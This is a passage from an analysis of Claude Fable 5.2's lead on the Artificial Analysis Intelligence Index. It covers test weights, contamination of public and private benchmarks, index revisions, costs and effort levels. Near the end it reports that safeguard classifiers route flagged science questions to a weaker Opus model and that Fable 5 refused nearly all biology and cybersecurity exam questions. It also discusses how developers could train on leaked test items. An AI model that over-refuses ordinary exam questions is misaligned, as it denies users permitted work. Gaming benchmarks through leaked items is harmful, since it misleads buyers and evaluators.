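The October scores varied much more than the coding ones. Astra scored 63%, Opus 5.5 59% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 58%, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 34% and Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, 20%. Most models with downloadable weights scored below 10%. The test counts for 15% of the index, so the 39-point difference between Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 is worth almost six index points.

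CritPt tests research-level physics. The model answers each problem with a number, a formula or a short program that computes the result, and it can run code in an offline sandbox while working. The benchmark's official server marks the answers, so no judge model's bias can affect the score.

The full test has 70 problems. When version 2 came out, seven leading models all solved the same 30 on all five attempts, and Artificial Analysis dropped those from the index. On the remaining 40, Astra scored 72% at high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol 69% and Opus 5.5 61%.

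Dropping the easy problems makes the differences between models look larger. If Astra and Opus 5.5 both solve the other 30 every time, their scores on the full test would be about 84% and 78%, a gap of six points instead of eleven. The harder subset is better for distinguishing strong models, while the full set gives a fairer idea of how often a physicist would notice the difference. The October figures predate the regrading in v5.0.1, so they may have changed slightly.

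The published summaries don't give Fable 5.2's scores on the two science tests, although ifanr lists scientific reasoning first among the model's strengths. If it won both, it scored above Astra's 63% and 72%. On the October figures, that would put it at least four points ahead of Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science and at least eleven ahead on CritPt. Together, those leads would add at least 1.7 index points.

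### General knowledge

The factual questions in AA-Omniscience cover 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering. The model has to answer from memory. GPT-5.6 Luna compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

Artificial Analysis publishes a net score for the test, in which a right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and declining to answer has no effect. Opus 5.5 led in October with 48. The index uses accuracy and the hallucination rate instead, so two models with the same net score can earn different amounts. For example, a model that gets 60% of questions right and 12% wrong has a net score of 48, and so does one that gets 70% right and 22% wrong. Under the index weights, the first earns 9.5 points and the second about 8.3, because the second gave wrong answers to most of the questions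 it didn't get right, instead of declining. So even if Fable 5.2's net score were published, it would not be enough to calculate exactly what the test added to its total.

HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Half of its 1,000 questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 of them include an image. Models work without tools, and those that cannot read images must answer the image questions from the text alone. GPT-5.6 Luna checks the final answers.

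HLE-Diamond is the only test for which the October announcement gives a score for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most expensive model before November, but it scored 60% on these academic questions, behind the cheaper Opus 5.5 at 68% and Astra at 64%. Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but Opus 5.5 scored 58% on the knowledge questions and Astra scored 50%. If Fable 5.2 now leads on HLE-Diamond, as its reported strength in knowledge suggests, it must have improved on Fable 5.1's score by more than eight points in ten weeks.

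### Where the six-point lead comes from

The published figures are incomplete, but they narrow down which tests put Fable 5.2 ahead of Opus 5.5. AA-Briefcase reduced its lead by 0.1 points. FrontierCode added almost nothing if the max-effort figures apply, or about half a point if Fable 5.2 did as well in the index as it did at xhigh effort. The other seven tests must account for the remaining 5.6 to 6.1 points.

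Two of those, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf, each count for only 5% of the index, so a gain of 10 percentage points on each would add one point in total. That leaves at least 4.6 points to come from Terminal-Bench 4.0, the two science tests, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond. Fable 5.2 would have to beat Opus 5.5 on those five tests by a weighted average of nearly 8 percentage points.

That fits ifanr's description of a lead based on science, knowledge and coding, with the coding part more likely to come from Terminal-Bench 4.0. It also fits the count of five first places. Fable 5.2 did not win AA-Briefcase and probably did not win AutomationBench-AA, so at least four of the five would come from the other three categories.

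On this evidence, a bank has reason to expect Fable 5.2 to improve on Opus 5.5 at running technical research, but not at producing memos and slide decks. If it mainly wants memos and slide decks, the overall lead of six points would be misleading.

### Public tests and private ones

A developer can train a model on the questions in a public test, either deliberately or by accident if the questions appear in text collected from the web. The model's score on the test then rises without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure.

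Four tests with private data make up half the index. The hard subset of CritPt is also private, which brings the private share to 60% by Artificial Analysis's count. The other 40% comes from HLE-Diamond, GDP.pdf and the two Terminal-Bench tests, and anyone can download the tasks for all four.

Keeping a test private protects against memorised answers, but developers can still train on similar material. Artificial Analysis publishes a small sample of AA-Briefcase tasks, and a public set of AA-Omniscience questions that it has calibrated to give much the same results as the private ones. These help outsiders understand the tests, but they also show developers what kind of material to train on. Such training may produce real improvement, since a model trained on thousands of realistic office projects could well become better at office projects.

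Private tests can also leak. FrontierCode's tasks are private, but they are set in open-source projects that anyone can read, and Artificial Analysis gives zero to any attempt that its scanner catches looking up the solution. Testers also have to send the questions to the developer when they test a model through the developer's own service. On AA-Briefcase, the judges need the marking criteria too, so about a third of the pass/fail criteria go to a Claude model. The tests stay private only if developers do not train on what they receive this way. I'm not aware of any evidence that a developer has done so, but a tester cannot rule it out from the scores.

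Some of Fable 5.2's lead probably comes from public tests, which Anthropic could have trained on. If those tests contributed nothing, the missing 5.6 points or more would have to come from CritPt, AA-Omniscience and AutomationBench-AA. Fable 5.2 would then have to beat Opus 5.5 by an average of almost 19 percentage points on those three. This is possible but unlikely, especially as Google's models seem to be ahead on automation.

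That is not evidence that it did. Humanity's Last Exam has been public since early 2025, and the best score on HLE-Diamond in October was only 68%, so the leading models had clearly not memorised the whole test. Fable 5.1 scored 60%, which also makes it hard to believe that Anthropic had been training its models heavily on the questions up to September.

Partial memorisation is harder to exclude. If a model learned the answers to 100 HLE-Diamond questions that it would otherwise have missed, its index score would rise by one point. The best check would be to compare Fable 5.2's gains over Opus 5.5 on the public tests with its gains on the private ones. On the two private tests with published figures for both models, AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode, the models score almost the same at max effort. But those tests measure office work and mergeable code, not science or academic knowledge, so Fable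 5.2 may have improved more in other areas. Its scores on CritPt and AA-Omniscience would be much more informative, because those tests cover science and knowledge with questions that developers cannot download.

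## Why 65 in November is not the same as 65 in June

On 9 June Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9. Five months later, Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis revised the index eight times in between, and none of the ten tests behind the June score is still in it unchanged, so the similar scores don't mean that Anthropic's Fable models made no progress.

When the company changes the tests, it also rescores existing models, so one model can have several scores. The table shows the published scores at max effort for the three Fable models and two others.

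| Date (2026) | Version | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | v4.0 | 64.9 | – | – | – | – |
| 16 June | v4.1 | 60 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 September | v4.1.1 | 62 | 66 | – | – | – |
| September | v4.3 | 50 | 53 | – | 53 | – |
| From 27 October | v5.0 | – | 49 | – | 57 | 58 |
| November | v5.0.1 | – | – | 65 | 57 | 59 |

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both lost points as Artificial Analysis revised its index, though nothing suggests that either model had got worse. Fable 5 lost almost five points in a week when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced v4.1. Under v4.3, Artificial Analysis put it at 50, and Fable 5.1 dropped from 66 to 53 within the month of its release. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the newer model at 49 under v5.0.

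The posts of 9 June and 1 September don't name the index version they used. The June post used v4.0, since it mentions Terminal-Bench Hard, which was removed from the index a week later. The September post used v4.1.1, since it came out three days before v4.2.

### What each revision changed

| Version | Removed | Added or changed | Weight on private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4.1 (16 June) | IFBench | Harder versions of Terminal-Bench, τ-Bench and GDPval-AA | 20% |
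| v4.1.1 (6 August) | – | New grader models for three tests, corrected τ³-Banking | 20% |
| v4.2 (4 September) | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | 40% |
| v4.3 (September) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | 45% |
| v4.3.1 and v4.3.2 (September) | – | New judges and a new method of fitting Elo ratings | 45% |
| v5.0 (27 October) | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, original CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | 60% |
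| v5.0.1 (November) | – | More robust grading for CritPt | 60% |

Artificial Analysis removed some tests because they were saturated, meaning the best models all scored too high for the test to separate them. These included IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, removed in June, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, removed in September. By then Fable 5.1 had scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so a rival with a perfect score would have beaten it by only 8.6 percentage points.

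The same problem had prompted a bigger reset in January. When v4.0 replaced three saturated tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported.

Artificial Analysis also wanted the index to look more like paid work. In v4.1, three agentic tests made up half of the index: GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking, which has the model handle a bank's customer service. The company has since shifted more weight to private data.

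Harder tests lower every model's score. Terminal-Bench 2.1 had a weight of 10%, so Fable 5.1's 91.4% on it added 9.1 points to the index. Its 52.0% on the replacement, Terminal-Bench 4.0, added 5.2, a loss of 3.9 points. GDP.pdf also had a weight of 10% at the time, and Fable 5.1's 26.2% on it added 2.6 points. A test on which the model matched its overall score of 66 would have added 6.6. These two changes account for roughly 8 of the 13 points that Fable 5.1 lost in September.

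Changes in grading can also move a score when the tests stay the same. Version 4.1.1 mainly changed the graders, and Fable 5 scored two points higher on it than on v4.1. Artificial Analysis reported that most models moved by less than a point in that update, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Elo ratings are even more sensitive. Fable 5's rating on GDPval-AA fell from 1,932 to 1,818 within a week in June because Artificial Analysis reset the scale to put human experts at 1,000 and brought in new judges.

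### How much better Fable 5.2 is than Fable 5.1

The best available comparison is between Fable 5.1 on v5.0 of the index and Fable 5.2 on v5.0.1. The two index versions have the same nine tests and weights, and differ only in how CritPt is graded. At max effort, the score rose 16 points, from 49 to 65. Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher at xhigh effort, with 50, and the gain from that score is 15 points.

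The new grading can't account for much of this. CritPt counts for 10% of the index, so even a change from 0% to 100% there would add only 10 points. The actual effect seems to have been tiny. Opus 5.5 went from 58 to 59 between the two versions, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* still gives that model 57.

Fable 5.2 also reasoned for longer. It produced 275 million output tokens on the index at max effort, while Fable 5.1 produced 110 million at xhigh. The longer reasoning may explain some of the gain, but Fable 5.1 scored a point lower at max than at xhigh, so letting it write more would probably not have closed the gap.

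A more serious complication is that v5.0 was unusually unfavorable to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on v4.3, but on v5.0 Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored 49. The revision removed SciCode, a scientific programming test on which Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra, and GDPval-AA, on which Fable 5.1 had set the record in September. Its new tests include Terminal-Bench-Science, on which Astra scored 63% and Fable 5.1 at most 58%.

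Astra can therefore serve as a fixed reference point. On the v5.0 tests alone, Anthropic's top model went from eight points behind Astra to eight points ahead, a gain of about 16 points. On the v4.3 tests, it started level with Astra, so the gain is about eight points. Neither mix of tests is the correct one, so the size of the improvement depends on which abilities matter to the reader.

A point on v5.0 also represents a smaller difference than a point on earlier versions. Moving Fable 5.1 from low to max effort raised its score by 8 points on v4.1.1 and by 11 on v5.0. Artificial Analysis found that the same change raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score by 20 points on v4.3 and by 29 on v5.0, and that the range for GPT-6.1 Sol doubled from 10 to 20. If v5.0 stretches differences by a factor of 1.4 to 2, 16 points today would have been about 8 to 12 on the older scales. This estimate is rough because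 the stretch may vary between models and across the scale.

Even 8 points would be twice the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which was 4 points on v4.1.1. Fable 5.2 also now leads HLE-Diamond, so it scored at least 8 points higher than Fable 5.1 on that test. The improvement was therefore substantial, even though the index score only moved from 64.9 to 65, and most of it came in the ten weeks between September and November.

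### The case against changing the index so often

In August, the blogger datamager tried to use the index to measure how much AI had improved since January 2025, and found that it couldn't be done. The top score had been 69 in August 2025. A year later Claude Opus 5 was in first place with 63, although the best models had clearly improved. By datamager's calculation, a single change in the version of the index had moved the published scores by about 30% on average, and by up to 50%.

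Changing the mix of tests can also change the apparent gap between groups of models. The best open-weights model (one that anyone can download and run) was three points behind the leader on v4.3 and 12 points behind on v5.0. A government judging whether freely available models were about to catch up would draw very different conclusions from the two numbers.

Some of the tests that Artificial Analysis removed still worked. Datamager estimated that GPQA Diamond was already saturated and that Terminal-Bench 2.1 would be by about October, and Artificial Analysis replaced both in September. But by the end of October it had also removed τ³-Banking and SciCode, which datamager expected to remain useful until after 2028. The company replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA because the new test covers a wider range of work and has a private test set. Those are good reasons to add the new test,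 but keeping the old one for a while, even at a low weight, would have made it easier to link the versions of the index.

In September, Artificial Analysis explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches, but that models were now improving too fast to wait for v5. It rescores models after each revision, so scores on the current leaderboard are comparable with one another, but not with scores from announcements made before the latest revision.

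For comparisons over time, the company launched a separate Progress Index alongside v5.0. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses it for charts of progress and keeps the Intelligence Index for current rankings. The method behind it is item response theory, which exam boards use to keep results comparable when the questions change. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, is datamager's example. In the standard version of the theory, each candidate has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones:

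Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose that a is 1 for every question. A model with an ability of 2 should get 88% on a test with a difficulty of 0, but only 50% on a test with a difficulty of 2. Its score drops by 38 points, while its estimated ability stays at 2. If a later model gets 73% on the harder test, its ability is 3, so it is better than the first model even though its score is lower than the 88% the first model got on the easier test.

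The calculation works only if some models have taken both tests, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a hard test or a weak model. Datamager used this approach to rebuild the history of the index from archived leaderboards, with OpenAI's o1 fixed at 1,200. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 1,571 and GPT-5.6 Sol, released about a year later, scored 1,900. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a similar measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Epoch AI warns that the units are arbitrary, so a rise of ten points means little by itself. The scale can still show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

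These methods solve the problem of changing difficulty, but they usually reduce a model to a single ability. Fable 5.1 and Astra were tied before the tests were made harder and eight points apart afterward. If they differed only in overall ability, harder tests could have widened or narrowed an existing gap, but should not have separated two tied models. The two models are good at different things, and anyone who builds a single scale has to decide how much each of those things counts.

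The choice of tests can also distort a trend while barely changing the ranking. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated models' abilities from their benchmark scores to measure how fast AI prices were falling for a given level of quality. The main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Zhu then excluded benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, but the annual price trend shifted by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original estimate. A stable leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that an index, including the Progress Index, measures the speed of progress correctly.

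### Fable 5.2's lead since November

First place had changed hands often before Fable 5.2. Opus 5 held it in August, and Fable 5.1 took it on 1 September. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that OpenAI's model had tied it for first. Astra had still been behind under v4.2 a few days earlier, so the move to v4.3 probably helped it. Opus 5.5 led when v5.0 came out on 27 October, and Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released the next day, now scores one point higher.

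Fable 5.2 started with a five-point lead over Carbon. Eight days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 62, five points more than GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). This cut Fable 5.2's lead to three points.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later. Artificial Analysis described it as a small gain over Carbon, at a lower cost per task, and did not announce a new leader. Its next three announcements, up to 1 December, covered a test of robot control, a new safety index and a small open-weights model that scored 20. By then, Fable 5.2 had been first for just over three weeks, longer than Fable 5.1 held the position alone.

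The November results also help show whether Fable 5.2 owes its position to public tests. Artificial Analysis placed it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on HLE-Diamond and on two private tests, CritPt and the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science, which is public. It also leads on two Artificial Analysis tests outside the index, by 1,318 to 1,271 Elo points at building 3D scenes and by 79 to 75 at controlling robots.

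A three-point lead is probably more than luck. In January, according to VentureBeat, Artificial Analysis put the index's 95% margin of error at less than 1% either way, based on more than ten repeats of the tests with certain models. That estimate applies to v4.0 and doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The rough standard error for a gap between two models, which does include it, is 1.0 to 1.5 points, so Fable 5.2 leads by two to three standard errors.

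The lead is much less secure against a change in the tests. Moving from v4.3 to v5.0 changed the gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra by eight points, and a change less than half that size in OpenAI's favour would put GPT-6.2 Astra first.

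## What the top score cost in money, time and tokens

Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index, more than any of the other 72 models in the cost ranking. Artificial Analysis ran it at max effort, and it took 44.1 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models. Over the whole index, it generated 275 million output tokens, against a median of 72.8 million, and processed 28.3 billion input tokens.

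Artificial Analysis publishes the same measurements for GPT-6 Astra, which was OpenAI's top model until 17 November and took the same nine tests at its own max setting.

| Measurement at max effort | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index score | 65 | 57 |
| Cost per task | $26.54 | $6.24 |
| Time per task | 44.1 minutes | 19.2 minutes |
| Output tokens, whole index | 275 million | 54.3 million |
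| Input tokens, whole index | 28.3 billion | 1.68 billion |
| Output speed | 103 tokens per second | 45 tokens per second |
| Wait for the first word of an answer | 232 seconds | 200 seconds |

Fable 5.2 generates tokens more than twice as fast as Astra but takes more than twice as long per task, because it generates about five times as many. Nearly all the time per task seems to be spent generating tokens. A separate Artificial Analysis listing gives Astra 22.2 minutes per task at 39 tokens per second, and multiplying time by speed gives about 52,000 tokens per task in both listings. The same calculation gives about 273,000 tokens for Fable 5.2. Because generation speed depends on how busy the developer's servers are, the times are less stable than the token counts.

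Fable 5.2 takes a long time to produce its first word because it reasons before it answers. The median wait for models in this price band is about 13 seconds. In 232 seconds, Fable 5.2 can write about 24,000 tokens of reasoning, which would cost about 95 cents.

### Working out the bill

The output is easy to price. At $40 per million tokens, 275 million tokens cost $11,000.

At the list price of $8 per million tokens, the input would cost $226,400, about twenty times the actual cost. The actual cost is lower because most of the input is the same text sent repeatedly. On an agentic task, the software usually sends the model the full record of the session at every turn, including the instructions, every earlier command and every result. Such tasks can take 20 to 100 turns, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk. Claude Opus 5 averaged 103 turns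 per AA-Briefcase task at max effort when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in July, so it would have received the opening instructions about that many times per task.

Developers can store repeated text in a cache and pay less each time the model rereads it. For Fable 5.2, Franzen lists prices per million tokens of $10 to store text for five minutes, $16 to store it for an hour, and $0.20 to read it back, which is 97.5% less than the ordinary input price.

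Suppose a task takes 100 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The final record is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has received 10.1 million tokens in total, which would cost $80.80 at the ordinary price. If the cache works perfectly, storing the 200,000 new tokens costs $2.00 and reading the other 9.9 million costs $1.98, for a total of $3.98. Halving the number of turns would cut the total input to about a quarter, so a model that takes fewer turns can save a lot of money.

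If all 28.3 billion input tokens were cache reads, they would cost $5,660 and the whole run would cost $16,660. This is a minimum because storing the text in the cache also costs money. If 1% of the input were newly stored text, the total would be about $19,400, and at 5% it would be about $30,500. Fully benchmarking Claude Opus 4.8 cost over $4,000, according to Conffab's summary, but the index had easier tests when that model came out.

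Artificial Analysis calculates its published costs using the cache hit rate it typically measures for a model in live use, rather than the rate during its own run. Customers whose software makes poor use of the cache would pay more for the same work.

### How the cost per task is weighted

The $26.54 is not the total bill divided by the number of tasks. Artificial Analysis works out the average cost of a task on each test, then combines the nine averages using the same weights as the score:

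Cost per task = sum over the nine tests of (weight × cost of the test ÷ number of tasks in it)

AA-Briefcase, with 91 long projects, and AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 short questions, each have a weight of 15%. If a project cost $50 and a question cost 5 cents, the average cost per task across the two tests would be $25.03 under this method, compared with $1.52 for a plain average over all 3,091 tasks.

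The weighting brings the published figure much closer to the price of a long agentic task than that of a single question. AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond contain almost four-fifths of the tasks in the index but have only a quarter of the weight. Someone who mostly asks Fable 5.2 single questions would pay far less than $26.54 for each, while a long coding job can cost more. Anthropic's own run of FrontierCode at max effort averaged $44.70 per task. If Artificial Analysis paid about the same, that test accounts for $6.71 of the $26.54, or about a quarter.

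Despite the cache discount, input probably makes up more than half of the cost per task. The estimated 273,000 output tokens cost about $10.90, which leaves about $15.60 for storing and rereading text.

### Why the cost rose when prices fell

Fable 5.1 cost $4.47 per task at low effort on v5.0 of the index. Artificial Analysis reports that its costs varied by up to 2.9 times across the five effort levels, which implies about $13 per task at max effort. Fable 5.2 costs about twice as much at max effort, even though its list prices are 20% lower.

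The cache prices also fell by 20%, so the same work would have cost $33.18 at Fable 5.1's prices. Fable 5.2 therefore used about 2.6 times as much paid text per task as Fable 5.1. The extra use added about $20 at the old prices, and the price cut saved less than $7.

Something similar happened in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and cut the price of cache reads from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. The cut saved about $1.40 per task, according to Artificial Analysis, but Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5, and the cost per task still rose from $3.14 to $3.76. In both cases, the announced price change would have been a poor guide to a customer's bill at max effort.

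The rise from $3.14 for Fable 5 to $26.54 for Fable 5.2 is also misleading because the tests changed. Fable 5.1 at max effort cost $3.76 per task in early September, $7.63 on v4.3 and about $13 on v5.0. Its prices stayed the same, but the newer tests take longer. Costs, like scores, aren't comparable across versions of the index.

### What lower effort buys

The summary that Artificial Analysis published with the score of 65 covers only max effort. The company gives scores for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at all five effort levels on the current set of tests.

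| Effort | Fable 5.1 score | GPT-6 Astra score | Astra's minutes per task | Astra's output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million |
| Medium | 43 | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million |
| High | 47 | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million |
| Xhigh | 50 | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million |
| Max | 49 | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million |

The first increases in effort bring most of the benefit. Raising Astra's effort from low to medium adds 9 points for 3.5 more minutes per task, while raising it from xhigh to max adds 2 points for almost 10 more minutes. Fable 5.1 scores one point lower at max, although the cost rises from $10.85 to about $13. The drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the extra money helped.

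Fable 5.2 shows the same pattern on FrontierCode. At max effort it scored 45.7%, lower than at xhigh, and cost about three times as much as xhigh. At high effort it cost $6.72 per task and scored almost the same as Opus 5.5 at max, which got 45.5%. Fable 5.2 therefore cost more than six times as much at max as at high effort for about the same score. If these figures also hold in Artificial Analysis's own run, using xhigh for this one test would have cut the overall cost by about $4.60 per task and raised the index score by half a point.

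Fable 5.1 scored 3 points lower at high effort than at its best setting, and Astra scored 2 points lower. If Fable 5.2 drops by a similar amount, it would score about 62 or 63. Its cost at high effort is harder to estimate. The ratio from FrontierCode would put it at about $4 per task, but if costs on the whole index vary with effort only as much as Fable 5.1's did, even low effort would cost about $9.

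The lowest settings are not necessarily good value. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) judges the model less effective at medium and low effort, and recommends it only for high-effort work. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic advises that developers considering max effort should usually move to a bigger model instead. Users of Opus 5.5 can do that, but Fable 5.2 is already the biggest model Anthropic offers to the public.

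### The Pareto frontier

A model is on the Pareto frontier for score and cost if no rival is both better and cheaper. The model with the highest score is always on it, whatever it costs, so Fable 5.2's place there doesn't show that it is good value for money. In September, Fable 5.1 was in a weaker position. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra matched its score of 53 on v4.3 for $3.26 per task instead of $7.63. On v5.0, Astra scored 57 for $6.24, while Fable 5.1's best result was 50 for $10.85. Astra's cheapest setting scored 43 for $1.42, and Fable 5.1's scored 38 for $4.47.

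GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62 and only Fable 5.2 scores higher, so Astra is also on the frontier unless a lower setting of Fable 5.2 reaches 62 for less money. The estimates for high effort suggest this is possible, so the choice between the two may be closer than their scores at max effort imply.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and costs about 17% less per task, so Carbon is not on the frontier. Neon is on the frontier if it costs less than GPT-6.2 Astra and no cheaper setting of a stronger model matches its score.

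Opus 5.5 scores 59, and its cost can be roughly estimated in two ways. On FrontierCode at max effort, it cost 29% as much as Fable 5.2, which would mean about $7.60 per task if the ratio held across the index. The second estimate uses September's costs per task, which were $2.34 for Opus 5 and $3.76 for Fable 5.1. According to Journal du Net's *Anthropic dégaine Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less than Opus 5, which would put it at about $5 per task on the current tests. By either estimate, Fable 5.2 costs about $20 more per task than Opus 5.5 and scores six points higher. If Google's models cost more than $5 per task, the lower estimate would put Opus 5.5 on the frontier.

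Opus 5.5 has half the list price of Fable 5.2, but it can cost more to use. On FrontierCode, Opus 5.5 at max effort cost $12.82 per task, almost twice as much as Fable 5.2 at high effort, for nearly the same score. A company that runs Opus 5.5 at max effort on hard coding jobs could save money by switching to Fable 5.2 at high effort.

The best open-weights model scored 46 on v5.0, between Astra's 43 at low effort and 52 at medium. To be on the frontier, it has to cost less than Astra at medium, which costs about $2.30 per task if Astra's costs rise in step with its output tokens. Open-weights models already faced strong low-cost competition in September. OpenAI held most of the frontier on v4.3, and Astra was the cheapest model at each score its five settings reached, according to an Artificial Analysis post archived by The Code. The best open-weights models at the time, GLM-5.3 and Kimi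 K3, both scored 44.

### The limit of capability and the score for a given budget

There is a good case for ranking models at maximum effort, because ranking them all at a moderate setting would hide abilities that users can easily buy. A government that wants to know what AI can do, or a physicist with an unsolved problem, cares whether any model can do the job, and $26.54 is trivial to either.

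Different developers use the name "max" for settings with very different levels of spending. Fable 5.2 at max costs more than four times as much per task as GPT-6 Astra at max, so some of the eight-point gap between them may reflect the larger budget.

The index also counts only single attempts. For the price of one Fable 5.2 task, a customer could run GPT-6 Astra four times and have $1.58 left. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed 97% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks and because the customer needs a reliable way to recognise the successful attempt. Good automatic tests provide this for software, but a strategy memo has no equivalent.

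A buyer has to compare the extra cost with the value of the extra successes. If the eight points between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra meant eight more completed tasks out of every hundred, each additional success would cost about $254, because Fable 5.2 costs $20.30 more per task. That is a good price if fixing a failure would take an engineer a day, but not if it would take half an hour. The index mixes success rates with Elo ratings and partial credit, so this calculation is only a starting point, and a company would need to substitute success rates from its own work. Franzen suggests using Fable 5.2 for jobs where retries already take up time and money, or as an adviser that a cheaper model consults when it gets stuck.

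Subscribers, by contrast, pay a fixed fee and have a usage quota. Mowshowitz runs Opus 5.5 at max effort for editing unless he is in a hurry, since he sees no reason to use less. For people like him, the main drawback of maximum effort is the wait.

In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) argues that the model suits work that can run overnight, such as searching for proofs or analysing legal documents, but not software in which a person waits for a reply. This is right at max effort but probably too broad for the model as a whole. GPT-6 Astra's wait for the first word falls from 200 seconds at max effort to 6 at medium, and Fable 5.1 took only 2.3 seconds at low effort. Fast mode could also cut Fable 5.2's time per task from 44 minutes to about 18 for roughly double the price, though that would still be slower than the median.

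Buyers who don't need this performance now can also wait for it to get cheaper. Conffab's summary reports that the cost of reaching a given level of intelligence falls 10 to 100 times within 6 to 18 months, which would bring the cost of a score of 65 down to between $0.27 and $2.65 per task. Zhu estimates a much slower decline of about 52% a year, which would leave the cost near $13 after one year. Even at the slower rate, a company that budgets for a large project in late 2027 at today's $26.54 per task would overestimate its cost.

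## How safeguards and fallback affect what was measured

Artificial Analysis lists the model that scored 65 as "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)" because another Claude model could answer when Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked a request. Artificial Analysis doesn't report in its summary how many answers came from a substitute, or which model it was. Figures for earlier Fable models suggest that using fallback lowered Fable 5.2's score by less than a point. Fable 5.2 could have lost first place if Artificial Analysis had counted blocked requests as failures.

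### The route of a flagged question

Suppose Artificial Analysis sends Fable 5.2 an HLE-Diamond question through Anthropic's API, asking how a certain virus evades the immune system. A classifier (a program that sorts requests by type) checks the question before the model receives it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the classifiers on Fable 5 screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models. Those on Fable 5.2 are probably similar.

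If the classifier flags the question, Anthropic's server sends it to an Opus model instead of Fable 5.2. The Opus model writes the answer, which counts toward Fable 5.2's score if it is correct.

On a long task, the switch to a fallback model can happen partway through. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Fable 5 (Anthropic's account of the model's tests and risks) reports that 20.9% of the model's Terminal-Bench trials triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Both models contributed to the results of those trials.

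The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so ordinary exam questions evidently trigger the safeguard classifiers too.

Passing such questions to a weaker model limits the help a malicious user can get. Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 to work on difficult scientific scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, according to system card passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An Opus model still helps considerably, and the difference between the two figures gives a rough idea of what the safeguard withholds.

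### How often a substitute answered

Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks when it tested Fable 5 on the index in June. Most of those tasks were science questions. The share was 9% on both Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience, but only 2% on the office tasks of GDPval-AA, as Artificial Analysis reported separately. For Fable 5.1, it reported the share of output tokens instead of tasks, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 supplied about 4% of them.

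The June and September figures don't show that fallback halved, because one is a share of tasks and the other a share of tokens, and the tests also changed between the two measurements. In a hypothetical test with 90 short questions that take 5,000 tokens each and ten long projects that take 100,000 each, a substitute model that answers nine of the short questions handles 9% of the tasks but writes only 3.1% of the tokens. If it instead takes over just one project halfway through, it handles 1% of the tasks and writes 3.4% of the tokens.

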